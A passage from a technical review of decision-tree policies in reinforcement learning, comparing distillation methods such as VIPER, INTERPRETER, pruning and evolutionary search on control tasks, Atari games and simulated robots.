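Hellouin de Menibus also rebuilt the ICCT method after being unable to run the original code. On lunar lander, the rebuilt version scored far below the original with one feature per leaf (107 against 190) and with two (78 against 258), but close to it with all features (279 against 301). The ten-week project left little time for tuning, so these scores are weak evidence against the original results, but they suggest that ICCTs with sparse leaves are harder to train. The thesis includes no distilled trees.

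Oblique trees have the same counting problem in their tests. *DiPRL* (2026), a study of policies in the form of small programs, uses two kinds of tree as baselines: VIPER with a depth limit of 6, which copies a PPO network with the same task and seed, and DTSemNets, which trains hard oblique trees by gradient descent. On a task with eight features, a full VIPER tree of depth 6 has 63 tests with two numbers each, or 126 numbers. An oblique tree of the same depth needs eight weights and a threshold per test, or 567 numbers.

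An oblique test can still be easy to understand if its weighted sum means something to the user. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) points out that such a sum resembles a bridge health index, which combines the condition of a bridge's parts into one score. The threshold then works like a trigger for repair.

### Whether people can follow the trees

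Two of the studies tested readability. Silva and colleagues gave 15 people a hardened cart-pole tree, a list of rules and a simplified neural network, and asked them to predict the action in five states. Participants worked faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as easier to understand and use. The simplification favoured the network. When participants later saw the full version, they said they would have given up on it.

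Paleja and colleagues asked 34 people to work out a car's acceleration and lane change from an ICCT, from the same ICCT written as a paragraph, and from a neural network. People were more accurate and much faster with the ICCT than with the network, and found it more interpretable. They did equally well with the tree and the paragraph. Participants were most accurate and fastest on their first attempt, perhaps because they grew tired or because the first questions were easier.

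Neither study included a distilled tree or compared different kinds of leaf. Their results favor trees over networks, but don't show whether eight leaves with formulas are easier to follow than 32 with fixed actions.

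## Distilled trees on Atari object features and simulated robots

Researchers have also tried tree policies on Atari video games and simulated walking robots, but almost all of these trees are distilled. A tree with eight leaves can match its neural teacher on Pong, but trees with 32 leaves can't match theirs on Tennis or on some of the robots. No one appears to have published an experiment comparing a distilled tree with a single tree trained directly on one of these tasks.

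### From pixels to object features

Neural networks usually play Atari games from the last four screens, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels. That makes 28,224 numbers, which a tree would have to test one at a time. If the ball in Pong covered a single pixel, determining whether it was in the upper or lower half of the screen would, in the worst case, require testing all 3,528 pixels in one half. A tree that has the ball's height as a feature needs only one test.

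Object features provide such numbers. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) describes software that lists the objects in an Atari game with their positions, sizes and colours. One of its two methods for finding them is to search for each object's colour in the parts of the screen where that object can appear. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the score, but the software can tell them apart because they never occupy the same area.

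The other way to locate objects is to read the console's 128 bytes of memory. To learn what each byte represents, Delfosse and colleagues let agents play while the colour method tracked the objects, and looked for bytes that changed along with each object's position. Reading the memory is about 50 times faster than searching the screen, and it also works for objects that blink or overlap. On seven games, the two methods agreed with an average F1 score (which penalises both missed and false detections) of 94%. The better of two neural networks trained to find objects scored 77%.

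Object positions seem to be enough input for many Atari games. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO networks on eight games, with three seeds each, using only the coordinates of moving objects in the last two frames. These networks did at least as well as PPO networks trained on pixels. But the software that extracts the objects treats fixed scenery as background, so it omits the maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man.

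A neural network can also compress the screen into a few numbers, but a tree that tests them is hard to interpret. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) fit trees to 16 such features in Ms. Pac-Man. One tree first checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173. A reader can follow the branches without learning anything about ghosts or pellets.

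### VIPER's tree for Pong

VIPER's best-known result, from 2018, is a tree that plays Pong perfectly. The return is points won minus points lost, undiscounted, so it ranges from −21 to 21. The teacher was a DQN that played from pixels and averaged 21.0 over 50 games. The tree's inputs were the ball's position and velocity, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of the agent's paddle. Bastani and colleagues call this a seven-dimensional state, although they list eight features. After 80 rounds of ten games each, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that also scored 21.0.

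They then compared VIPER with plain DAgger by training trees with depth limits from 4 to 16 and recording the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Return | VIPER, nodes | DAgger, nodes | DAgger's size relative to VIPER's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 | 4 times |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 | 27 times |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 | 10 times |

Bastani and colleagues describe VIPER's trees as ten times smaller, but the ratio varies widely with the target return. Raising the target from 20 to a perfect 21 makes VIPER's tree six times larger. They don't report how many times they repeated the training, so it is unclear how much these sizes depend on chance.

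A program can calculate how far a given state's features may change before a tree could choose a different action. This took under 3 seconds per state for VIPER's perfect tree and 36 to 40 seconds for DAgger's larger one. For a neural network, a leading verification tool took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

Bastani and colleagues also built a simpler version of Pong with known physics, in which the agent only has to keep the ball in play. VIPER's tree for this game had 31 nodes and achieved a perfect average return in tests, lasting the full 250 steps. An automatic prover nevertheless found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. Adding one test at the top of the tree fixed this, and the prover then confirmed that the corrected tree never loses.

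Later work suggests that Pong requires fewer than 769 nodes. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) used the same game and teacher with a "tree-size" limit of 80. They don't define the unit, but if it means nodes or leaves, their trees had at most 159 nodes. Over three seeds, their method scored 21.0 and VIPER did about as well.

Their experiment also shows how much VIPER gains from training on the states its student visits. When VIPER trained only on the teacher's games, its return fell to −7.6, while Li and colleagues' method reached 21.0 from the same kind of data. Their method makes CART minimise the total return lost by choosing wrong actions, as estimated by the teacher's Q-values, rather than the number of wrong actions. VIPER's weights reflect only the worst action in each state.

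### How deep VIPER's trees need to be

In *MoËT*, Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) raised VIPER's depth limit one level at a time to find where more depth stopped helping. They trained at least five trees at each depth, using up to 200,000 records per tree, and measured undiscounted return and fidelity, the share of steps on which the tree chose the teacher's action.

| Task | Depths tried | Depth at which VIPER stopped improving | Teacher's return |
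|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 200-step limit | 1 to 15 | 8 | 200 |
| Mountain car | 1 to 20 | 12 | −105.3 |
| Acrobot | 1 to 20 | 15 | −68.6 |
| Lunar lander | 1 to 30 | 20 | 190.9 |
| Pong | 1 to 35 | 30 | 21.0 |

Shallower trees than these can also give a good return, because fidelity can keep rising after the return has reached its maximum. In 2018, VIPER reached a return of 21 on Pong with a depth limit of at most 16. In the 2026 experiments, a distilled tree of depth 2 reached 200 on cart-pole, compared with the depth of 8 in this table.

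On lunar lander, the best VIPER tree scored around 215, above its teacher's 190.9. But Vasic and colleagues picked it from a large number of trees. They don't report how many leaves it had, and a limit of 20 levels allows up to about a million.

Their own method, MoËT, uses weighted sums of all the features to divide the states among several trees. It scored over 260 on lunar lander. On cart-pole, it reduced the policy to a single oblique test that scored 200 and agreed with the teacher more than 99% of the time. VIPER's best cart-pole tree had a depth of 6 and agreed 97% of the time. The teachers' decision boundaries were evidently slanted, and the axis-aligned trees needed extra levels to approximate them.

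### INTERPRETER and tests on two features

Oblique tests are easier to read when they are limited to the difference between two features. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, a distillation method whose tests use either one feature or such a difference. In an Atari game, the paddle's height minus the ball's height shows whether the paddle is too high, and an object's current position minus its previous one gives its speed.

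The method works as follows:

1. Remove features that never change, such as the horizontal position of a paddle in Pong.
2. Run the teacher for 10,000 steps and record its actions.
3. Add a column to the records for the difference between each pair of features.
4. Fit a tree with ordinary CART, up to a maximum number of leaves.
5. Continue as in DAgger, with 10,000 steps per round, until there are ten trees.
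6. Keep the tree with the highest return, convert it to a short Python program and merge redundant branches.

CART doesn't need to change, because the difference between two features is just another column. But the number of columns grows quickly with the number of features. Seaquest has 172 features, which form 14,706 pairs. Removing the constant features leaves 54, which form 1,431 pairs. Without this step, the program ran out of memory on the games with the most objects.

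Kohler and colleagues tested INTERPRETER on eight Atari games and on four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The Atari teachers were PPO networks trained on object features for 20 million steps. For the robots, the teachers were soft actor-critic networks from a public library. Most experiments used three to five runs. They give tree sizes in nodes, with a maximum of twice the number of leaves, so "16 nodes" means eight leaves. The table sorts the tasks by whether the tree's return matched the teacher's.

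| Tasks | Result |
|---|---|
| Asterix, Pong, Space Invaders | Eight leaves are enough to match or beat the teacher |
| Boxing, Freeway, Kangaroo, Seaquest | 32 leaves match or beat the teacher on three of the four and come close on the other |
| Tennis | No match with up to 32 leaves |
| HalfCheetah, Swimmer (robots) | Match |
| Hopper, Walker2d (robots) | No match |

The Pong tree that Kohler and colleagues print has seven tests and eight leaves and scores 15.5, while VIPER needed 31 nodes just to match its opponent's score. The teachers and features differed, and so did the versions of the game, since INTERPRETER's repeated some of the agent's actions at random. But the tests probably account for much of the gap. Three of the seven compare the vertical positions of the paddle and the ball, which VIPER's trees could only approximate with a series of single-feature tests.

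When Kohler and colleagues restricted INTERPRETER to axis-aligned tests, none of its trees came close to the teacher's performance on the Atari games. The largest INTERPRETER trees had about 32 leaves. VIPER's perfect Pong tree is also axis-aligned but has 385 leaves, so such trees can succeed if they are large enough.

### What goes wrong on Tennis and on two-legged robots

Tennis resembles Pong, but the players also move up and down the court and change ends. Kohler and colleagues split the game by which player was higher on the screen, distilled a tree with 16 leaves for each case, and used a single test to choose between the two trees. This combination outperformed the single trees with 16 and 32 leaves.

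The combined policy is a tree with 32 leaves, and its first test uses the difference between two features, which INTERPRETER allows. A better tree therefore existed within the size limit, but CART did not find it. Greedy splitting is a likely reason, as it was on the XOR problem. The two smaller trees may also have benefited from separate training data for each end.

Whether a tree succeeds on the simulated robots may depend on what happens after a mistake. In the standard versions of Hopper and Walker2d, a fall ends the episode, so the robot loses all later reward. In HalfCheetah and Swimmer, the episode continues and a poor step only slows the robot down. Kohler and colleagues suggest instead that some of the teachers' policies are too complex for small trees.

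Other results on HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional running robot with six motors, differ greatly. In 2018, VIPER distilled a PPO network that scored 4,189 into a tree that scored 4,014 but had 9,757 nodes. In 2026, Ringer and Tokic found that distilled trees limited to 1,024 leaves scored well below their teachers on both HalfCheetah and Walker2d. INTERPRETER's much smaller trees matched their teacher on HalfCheetah, perhaps because they used oblique tests or because that teacher was easier to copy. Nobody has compared these methods using the same teacher.

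### Matching a teacher that has learned the wrong thing

A tree that matches its teacher's return can also reproduce its faults. In Seaquest, the player is supposed to rescue divers, but the game awards points for shooting enemies. Neither the network nor the INTERPRETER tree brought the divers they had collected to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one rule at the top of the tree that makes the submarine rise once it has a diver. This raised the share of games in which the agent saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%.

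In Pong, the printed tree tests the height of the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball almost exactly. When Kohler and colleagues changed the game so that the opponent stopped moving after each hit, the tree's return dropped. Replacing the paddle's height with the ball's in that test prevented the drop and did not lower the return in the ordinary game. A repair like this would be hard to make in a network, or in a tree with 385 leaves.

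### Whether VIPER's weights make trees smaller

INTERPRETER can run with or without VIPER's weights. On Pong, trees with the same number of nodes had similar returns on average either way. Kohler and colleagues point out that this contradicts the 2018 finding that VIPER's trees are about ten times smaller than DAgger's.

They suggest three possible reasons. The PPO teachers had no Q-values, so the weights came from action probabilities. The trees used oblique tests. And the researchers limited the number of leaves, whereas the 2018 experiment limited depth.

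The third difference could explain much of the contradiction. Under a depth limit, CART keeps splitting each branch until its records all have the same action or it reaches the limit. VIPER draws few records from states where the action hardly matters, so its tree may stop splitting there earlier than DAgger's. A leaf limit stops both trees at the same size. VIPER's advantage would then come partly from how the trees were cut off, but no experiment has tested this.

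A larger study from 2025 also gives some support for the first reason. Its Atari teachers were DQNs with real Q-values, and the version with VIPER's weights did better than plain DAgger on those games.

### Forty thousand distilled policies

That study, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025), compares linear policies, axis-aligned trees, oblique trees and small neural networks to find which kind offers the best combination of return and readability. Each kind of tree came in five sizes and the networks in four, which made 15 types of student in all, counting the linear policy. The teachers came from the same public library as INTERPRETER's robot teachers. They were trained with PPO and DQN for classic control tasks such as cart-pole, soft actor-critic for the robots, and DQN for Atari.

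Kohler and colleagues list tree sizes from 4 to 128 nodes but also give the maximum number of leaves as twice the number of nodes. These can't both be right, since about half of a tree's nodes are leaves. The largest trees therefore had either about 64 leaves or up to 256.

Kohler and colleagues used two measurements in place of human readers. The time a policy takes to compute one action represents the effort of working out a single decision by hand, and its size in bytes represents the effort of reading all of it. A deep tree can be fast but large, because each decision uses only one path. To make the measurements comparable, they rewrote every policy as plain Python without loops or array operations. Before this step, policies of the same type but very different sizes had almost the same scores.

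The readability ranking of the policy types depended on the measurement. Trees scored better than networks when readability was measured by computing time, but a network could score better than a tree with a similar number of parameters when it was measured by size in bytes. Neither measurement shows whether the features mean anything to a person, so a test of "feature 12" would score as well as a test of the ball's height.

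The next table gives each policy's average undiscounted return over 100 episodes, rescaled so that random play scores 0 and the teacher scores 1.

| Tasks | Distilled policies | Typical return | Type that most often did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight classic control tasks | About 35,000 | Almost always matches the teacher | Small networks |
| Four MuJoCo robots | About 5,000 | Below the teacher on average | None singled out |
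| Four Atari games | About 400 | Below the teacher on average | Trees |

The Atari result comes from about 1% of the policies, with five repetitions per setting, so it is much less certain than the result for classic control. Still, it makes sense that trees do relatively well on Atari, because in many games the right action changes abruptly when one object passes another. A tree can represent that change with a single test, while a linear policy can't represent it.

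On individual tasks, Kohler and colleagues judged policies against a fixed return threshold instead of the teacher's return. Fairly readable policies passed the threshold on Pong (14 points) and HalfCheetah (3,000). A tree gave the best combination of return and readability on Pong, and a small network did so on lunar lander. No distilled policy of any type reached the 2,000-point threshold on Seaquest, which had 180 features in this study.

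In a model trained to predict the readability scores of the best policies from properties of the task, the number of features was the most important property for both measurements of readability. But there are only 16 tasks, and those with the most features are all Atari games, so the effect of the number of features is hard to separate from that of the games themselves. Li and colleagues provide a counterexample. They distilled a network that played a commercial fighting game with about 200 features, and their best trees averaged 195 while the network averaged 194, although the size of these trees is unknown.

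The 2025 study also compared ways of collecting data, and DAgger clearly outperformed behavioural cloning on classic control and the robots. The ICCT experiments on simulated driving and Li and colleagues' test of VIPER on Pong gave similar results, but in the SYMPOL study the simple distilled trees did about as well as VIPER's.

### The missing comparison with direct learning

None of these studies trains a single tree directly on the reward. The studies that compare direct training with distillation use other tasks. Vos and Verwer tested DTPO and VIPER on 17 problems, none of them an Atari game or a walking robot. The ICCT experiments come closest to simulated robots because their inverted pendulum task normally runs in MuJoCo, but that task is a cart-pole variant with a single motor.

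The gap exists partly because researchers have regarded trees as unsuitable for direct training. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, Acero and Li (2024) trained neural controllers for a legged robot and then distilled them, partly into boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. They distilled because such models lack usable derivatives. SYMPOL, ICCTs and DTPO have shown that single trees can be trained directly despite this problem.

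Exact solvers still can't be used, because 128 bytes of memory can take 2^1024 values, too many states to list in a table. DTPO and SYMPOL don't need such a table, but on a game with 180 features they would have to search far more candidate tests than on cart-pole to find useful ones. Their published versions also use axis-aligned tests, and small trees with such tests did poorly on Atari even when they had a teacher to copy.

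Researchers have also learned compact, readable policies other than trees directly on Atari. *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* (2018) describes small programs evolved to play 61 games from pixels. Some of these programs play about as well as people. The programs can apply mathematical operations to the whole screen at once, so they avoid the problem of testing single pixels. The study doesn't compare them with distilled policies.

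A fair comparison of direct learning and distillation would give both the same object features, kinds of test and number of leaves. Tennis would be a good first game, because a better 32-leaf tree than the one INTERPRETER found is known to exist.

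## Distilled trees that are then pruned or evolved

After CART fits a distilled tree, researchers can prune or rewrite it and keep the changes that preserve its return. They can also use the teacher's estimates of return while fitting the tree. These methods combine distillation with direct learning. On lunar lander, where most small axis-aligned trees had failed, one of these methods produced an 18-test tree that solves the task in 91% of episodes. When the same search started from random trees, without a teacher, it found no tree that solved the task in more than 10% of episodes. All returns in this section are undiscounted.

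### Fitting a tree to lost return

The method that Li and colleagues tested on Pong in 2021 makes CART minimise lost return instead of wrong actions. It measures the loss with the teacher's advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is zero for the teacher's best action and negative for worse ones. Ideally the sum would cover the states the tree visits, but nobody knows those before building the tree, so Li and colleagues substitute the states in the teacher's records:

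loss(T) = −Σ A(s, T(s)).

This charges the tree only for the action it takes, whereas VIPER weights a state by its worst action. In a made-up example, one leaf has to cover two states, each recorded once, with these Q-values:

| State | Left | Right | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9.9 | −90 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 5 |

A and B share a leaf, but the teacher goes left in A and right in B. VIPER gives A a weight of 100 and B a weight of 5, so the leaf becomes "left", which loses 5 points in B. The new loss is 5 for "left" and 0.1 for "right", so the leaf becomes "right".

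The teacher's states are a good substitute only if the tree behaves much like the teacher, which a small tree may not. Li and colleagues therefore tested a second version that adds a fixed penalty, α, for each disagreement with the teacher. They compared both versions with behavioural cloning and with VIPER's weights, using only records from the teacher's episodes. The table shows average returns over ten runs, with tree size given as the maximum number of tests. Li and colleagues call this the number of nodes, but their one-node trees can reach the top in mountain car, which requires at least one test.

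| Task | Tests | Cloning | VIPER's weights | Lost return | Lost return plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 200 steps | 3 | 175.7 | 171.7 | 17.8 | 175.7 |
| Cart-pole, 200 steps | 7 | 167.8 | 181.2 | 112.5 | 194.0 |
| Cart-pole, 200 steps | 31 | 190.0 | 168.6 | 199.2 | 194.7 |
| Mountain car | 3 | −118.3 | −118.3 | −118.7 | −118.4 |
| Mountain car | 7 | −107.7 | −110.0 | −105.8 | −105.3 |
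| Mountain car | 31 | −105.5 | −105.5 | −106.0 | −100.0 |
| Acrobot | 3 | −85.7 | −92.6 | −83.5 | −82.5 |
| Acrobot | 7 | −82.4 | −88.5 | −94.8 | −86.9 |
| Acrobot | 31 | −93.6 | −98.5 | −90.0 | −82.5 |

On cart-pole, trees trained without the penalty in the loss fail when they have three tests but nearly reach the maximum return when they have 31. This would be expected if small trees drift away from the states the teacher visits.

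Li and colleagues report that their method had the highest return in 15 of 18 combinations of task and size, counting the best of its four versions. The version in the last column beats both cloning and VIPER's weights in ten combinations, ties in one and loses in seven. They chose its α from five values based on return, and they don't report the variation between runs. In a driving simulator with about 200 features, the penalised version averaged 16.0, the cloned tree 15.4 and the network 16.6, with standard deviations of about 7. Changing the loss seems to help a little, but these experiments don't show a large gain over cloning.

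### Pruning trees of up to 1,024 leaves

The teacher's Q-values only estimate how much a change to the tree will reduce return. Ringer and Tokic (2026) measured this reduction by running the pruned tree. They took trained networks from a public library, distilled each into a tree with at most 1,024 leaves, and then removed branches.

It is unclear whether their trees are axis-aligned. They followed INTERPRETER, the distillation method of Kohler and colleagues, which by default tests differences between two features as well as single features. But the standard tree program they used tests one column at a time, and they don't mention adding columns for the differences. Their leaf counts are therefore not safe to compare with those of trees known to be axis-aligned.

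The next table shows the returns before pruning. Each task had one teacher, and Ringer and Tokic don't report how many trees they distilled from it. The figures after ± appear to be standard deviations across episodes.

| Task | Teacher's algorithm | Teacher | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | PPO | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 |
| Cart-pole | PPO | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| HalfCheetah | Soft actor-critic | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
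| Lunar lander | PPO | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| Lunar lander, variable thrust | Soft actor-critic | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| Mountain car | DQN | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| Mountain car, variable push | Soft actor-critic | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| Pendulum | PPO | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
| Swimmer | TD3 | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| Walker2d | Soft actor-critic | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

Only the HalfCheetah and Walker2d trees fall far short of their teachers, with about half the return. Ringer and Tokic think 1,024 leaves are too few for these robots. The HalfCheetah tree still outscored VIPER's 2018 tree by about 1,000 points, because VIPER's tree nearly matched its teacher but that teacher was much weaker. The two experiments may have used different versions of the robot, so the scores may not be directly comparable.

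On lunar lander, the tree beat its teacher network by 84 points. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. The network was also weak, scoring more than 90 points below the average PPO network in the SYMPOL study. A completed landing earns 100 points, so the network may often have hovered or kept firing its engines near the ground, where the tree switched them off. INTERPRETER also keeps the tree with the highest return out of ten, which may have widened the gap.

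The pruning method assumes that nodes the agent seldom visits matter least. It works as follows:

1. Run the tree and count the visits to each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes. The batch size starts at 32 for a tree with 1,024 leaves.
3. Measure the return of the smaller tree. If it is too low, restore the nodes, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
4. Merge neighbouring leaves that hold the same action, count the visits again and return to step 2.
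5. When no candidates are left, retry the nodes that failed earlier, and stop once none of them can go.

The return check is necessary because a rarely visited node may handle an emergency. The user sets how much return a single pruning step may lose and a floor for the return overall. Suppose the original tree scores 200, a step may lose 10 points and the floor is 160. The first pruned tree must score at least 190. If it scores 192, the next must score at least 182, and no tree may score below 160. The pseudocode in the appendix instead uses the lower of the two limits, so the return could keep falling below the floor.

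Ringer and Tokic also tried cutting every branch at a fixed depth, and replacing a branch with a leaf when nearly all its records had the same action. The method with the return check did best on most tasks. As trees shrank, the return on most tasks stayed steady at first, then dropped sharply once a tree became too small. On acrobot, pruning briefly raised the return. The cart-pole tree could shrink to six leaves without losing return.

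They print detailed figures only for lunar lander with variable thrust:

| Leaves | Return | Share of teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52% |
| 33 | 194.1 | 74% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 64% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves keeps 87% of the original tree's return with 3% of its leaves, and still counts as solving the task. It also scores 69 points more than the tree with 116 leaves. Some of this rise and fall in return is probably due to chance, since the standard deviations range from 91 to 164 points. Picking the best tree from a long list also favours trees that scored well by luck, so it is worth testing the chosen tree again on new episodes.

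Visit counts can also reveal redundant tests. Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, distilled a tree whose tests are nonlinear formulas, then adjusted the formulas to raise the return without changing the tree's shape. On one task with three possible torques, the adjusted tree chose one torque in 7,736 of 10,000 states, another in 2,264, and never chose zero torque. Three of its tests were therefore redundant, leaving a policy with a single test. That test compares one feature with the cube root of an expression containing another, so the policy is small but not easy to read.

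### Evolution from a distilled tree

Pruning can only remove tests, so it cannot produce the best small tree if that tree needs a threshold the large tree lacks. Costa's thesis, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Evolutionary Decision Trees* (2025), describes MENS-DT-RL, a method that can also add and change tests. The thesis includes the 2024 journal article in which Costa and three colleagues introduced the method.

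The method first trains a network and distils it into a tree with DAgger and CART. "Reward Pruning" then works upwards from the bottom of the tree and tries replacing each test with one of the two branches below it. It keeps the change if either the tree's fitness or its success rate is at least as high as before. The success rate is the share of episodes that reach a set return, such as 200 on lunar lander.

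The pruned tree then joins a population of random trees with up to three levels. In each generation, random mutations insert or remove tests, move thresholds, switch features or change the actions in leaves. Evolution favours trees with high fitness, defined as

fitness = average return − standard deviation of return − α × number of nodes.

Each fitness measurement takes 100 episodes. The α is 2 for lunar lander and 0.1 for the other tasks.

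Costa ran this search from three starting points: random trees only, random trees plus the distilled tree, and random trees plus the pruned distilled tree. The random start is a form of direct learning, so comparing it with the other two shows what the teacher contributes when the search method stays the same. The tasks included cart-pole with a 500-step limit, mountain car, lunar lander, and a maize simulation in which the agent decides each day how much nitrogen to add to a field. Costa ran each version 50 times, or 30 for maize, and tested every final tree on 1,000 new episodes. The table gives average returns, with average numbers of nodes in brackets.

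| Task | Network | Random start | Distilled start | Distilled and pruned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500.0 | 499.9 (6.4) | 500.0 (6.8) | 500.0 (6.9) |
| Mountain car | −113.0 | −113.0 (7.4) | −106.3 (7.0) | −106.7 (7.1) |
| Lunar lander | 254.3 | −52.4 (5.8) | 242.1 (278.8) | 223.5 (50.0) |
| Maize | 59.2 | 2.6 (12.1) | 57.3 (69.7) | 56.7 (9.9) |

The teacher made no difference on cart-pole. All three versions found trees with two tests that balanced the pole for 500 steps in every evaluation episode, so two tests are enough even for the longer version of the task.

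On mountain car, starting evolution from distilled trees helped even though the teacher network was poor. The network reached the success threshold of −110 in 39% of episodes, and the trees evolved from its distilled copies reached it in 74%. Selecting trees by return can evidently correct some of a teacher's mistakes, which ordinary distillation would copy.

On maize, the average tree from a random start did much worse than never fertilising, which scores 42.5. But the best of the 30 random-start trees scored 56.2, close to the 57.7 of the best tree from a pruned start, and both trees have two tests. Someone who does 30 runs and keeps the best tree therefore loses little without the teacher on this task.

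The teacher mattered most in the lunar lander task. The best tree that started from a pruned one has 37 nodes, a return of 237.7 and a success rate of 91%. Its root tests whether one of the spacecraft's legs touches the ground, and other branches slow the descent or correct the tilt. Costa points out that a single-feature test can't check whether either leg is touching, so treating both legs alike would require a duplicate branch.

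Costa did not run VIPER and took the other tree results from earlier work. On mountain car, an evolutionary method by Custode and Iacca (2023) had produced a 13-node tree with a return of −101.7. Costa's best trees are smaller but slightly slower, with returns of −102.5 for nine nodes and −106.5 for seven. On lunar lander, a 19-node tree from the soft-tree method of Silva and colleagues scored −78.4. Dhebar and colleagues' nonlinear tree scored 235.0 and succeeded in 99% of episodes, more often than Costa's.

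The fitness formula affects which trees survive. With α = 2, the average results imply a fitness of about −371 for lunar lander trees evolved from an unpruned start and −96 for those evolved from a random start. The trees from the unpruned start usually land and the others don't, but the penalty for their 279 nodes outweighs the reward for landing. If the distilled tree is pruned first, the search can produce policies that are both good and small, and the average final fitness rises to about 46.

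Costa also varied the formula on mountain car. Without the size penalty, trees from the distilled start grew from 7 nodes to about 25, but their average return rose by less than three points. Costa concludes that penalising the standard deviation raises the success rate, and the results support this when the size penalty is also present. But the highest success rate, 81%, came from an unpruned distilled start with selection on average return alone, which produced trees of about 22 nodes.

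### How many nodes matter, and what selection adds

Several of these trees can lose about nine-tenths of their nodes with little effect on the return. Ringer and Tokic's lunar lander tree lost 13% of its return when it shrank from 1,024 leaves to 32. Andriushchenko and colleagues shrank the network-protocol tree by nine-tenths, and it lost less than 1% of its return. Their program also searched for a small tree directly on a model of a consensus protocol, in which several computers must agree on a value. It found a tree with ten tests that achieves 93% of the best possible performance, while an exact copy of an optimal policy was about 38 times larger.

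Lunar lander with fixed engine commands gives the clearest comparison with direct learning, because the SYMPOL study used trees of similar sizes.

| Method | Average nodes | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Simple distillation, depth 5 (Marton and colleagues) | 59.8 | −197 |
| SYMPOL (Marton and colleagues) | 55.0 | −57 |
| Distilled, pruned and evolved (Costa) | 50.0 | 223 |
| Simple distillation, depth 8 (Marton and colleagues) | 270.2 | −150 |
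| Distilled and evolved (Costa) | 278.8 | 242 |

At about 50 nodes, the distilled trees of Marton and colleagues score 140 points below SYMPOL, while Costa's score 280 above it. Selection on return doesn't fully explain Costa's higher score. When evolution started from an unpruned distilled tree, the average return hardly changed over the generations while the tree shrank, so Costa's distilled trees must already have been able to land, unlike Marton and colleagues' trees of about 270 nodes. Marton and colleagues' limit of eight levels may explain much of this difference, since VIPER's trees kept improving on this task up to a depth of 20 in the study by Vasic and colleagues. Selection on return then reduced Costa's trees to about a fifth of their size and lowered their return by 19 points.

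On the version with variable thrust, pruning shows no clear advantage over fitting a small tree from the start. At 32 leaves, Ringer and Tokic's pruned tree scored 206, while directly learned ICCTs with fixed actions averaged 192 and ordinary DAgger trees averaged 185. However, the teachers differed, and the 206 comes from a single tree picked from many.

No one has tried return-guided pruning or Costa's evolution on the larger FrozenLakes or the XOR problem, where exact search beat VIPER by the widest margins. Pruning alone may not help much there. On FrozenLake, a small tree may need a different route from the teacher's, and the large tree being pruned contains only the teacher's route. Mutation could find the new route, but it would have to change several tests and actions together, and most trees with only some of those changes would probably lead the agent into a hole.

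## Tree controllers for buildings, networks and drones

Engineers have used tree policies to control heating, home batteries, video players and simulated drones. These trees range from a few tests to more than 4,000, because a person can read only a small tree but a computer can run or check a very large one. None of the studies compares a directly learned tree with a distilled one, although two teams used the same simulated house. Paleja and colleagues did make that comparison for simulated driving. In buildings, trees don't always beat the simple rules already in the controller.

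### Reading, running and checking a tree

Each decision follows only one path through the tree, so speed hardly limits the number of leaves. A balanced tree with 16 leaves needs four comparisons per decision, and one with 4,096 leaves needs 12.

In *Solving Offline Reinforcement Learning with Decision Tree Regression*, Koirala and Fleming (2024) controlled simulated robots with the combined output of either 100 trees of up to 11 levels or 1,000 trees of up to six. Policies of that size are too large for anyone to read in full, but they are fast. On a hopping robot, a decision took about 0.3 milliseconds, compared with 23 for a neural network that earned a similar return.

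How tree size affects checking depends on the requirement. Some requirements concern one decision at a time, such as "turn the heating up when the room is too cold". Each leaf covers a known range of states, so a program can check the leaves one by one, and doubling their number roughly doubles the work. For a requirement about a sequence of decisions, such as "the drones rarely collide", the program must also work out which situations can follow one another, and the number of situations may matter more than the size of the tree.

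### Two approaches to the same heat pump

*TreeC* (Ruddick, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2023) learns trees directly, representing each one as a list of numbers. A tree with 20 tests needs 61 numbers: 20 features, 20 thresholds and 21 leaf actions. An evolutionary algorithm generates random lists, simulates the resulting trees, and shifts later lists towards the best ones. The method then removes any leaves that the tree never reached in training. The researchers ran this five times for each task and kept the tree with the best training score.

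In one task, the tree sets the power of a heat pump in a simulated house every 15 minutes. Its splits can use the electricity price, the indoor temperature, the two comfort limits and the time of the week. The researchers tested it over two fortnights under three pricing schemes. The table shows how far each type of controller was, on average, from the lowest cost and the best comfort that any controller achieved.

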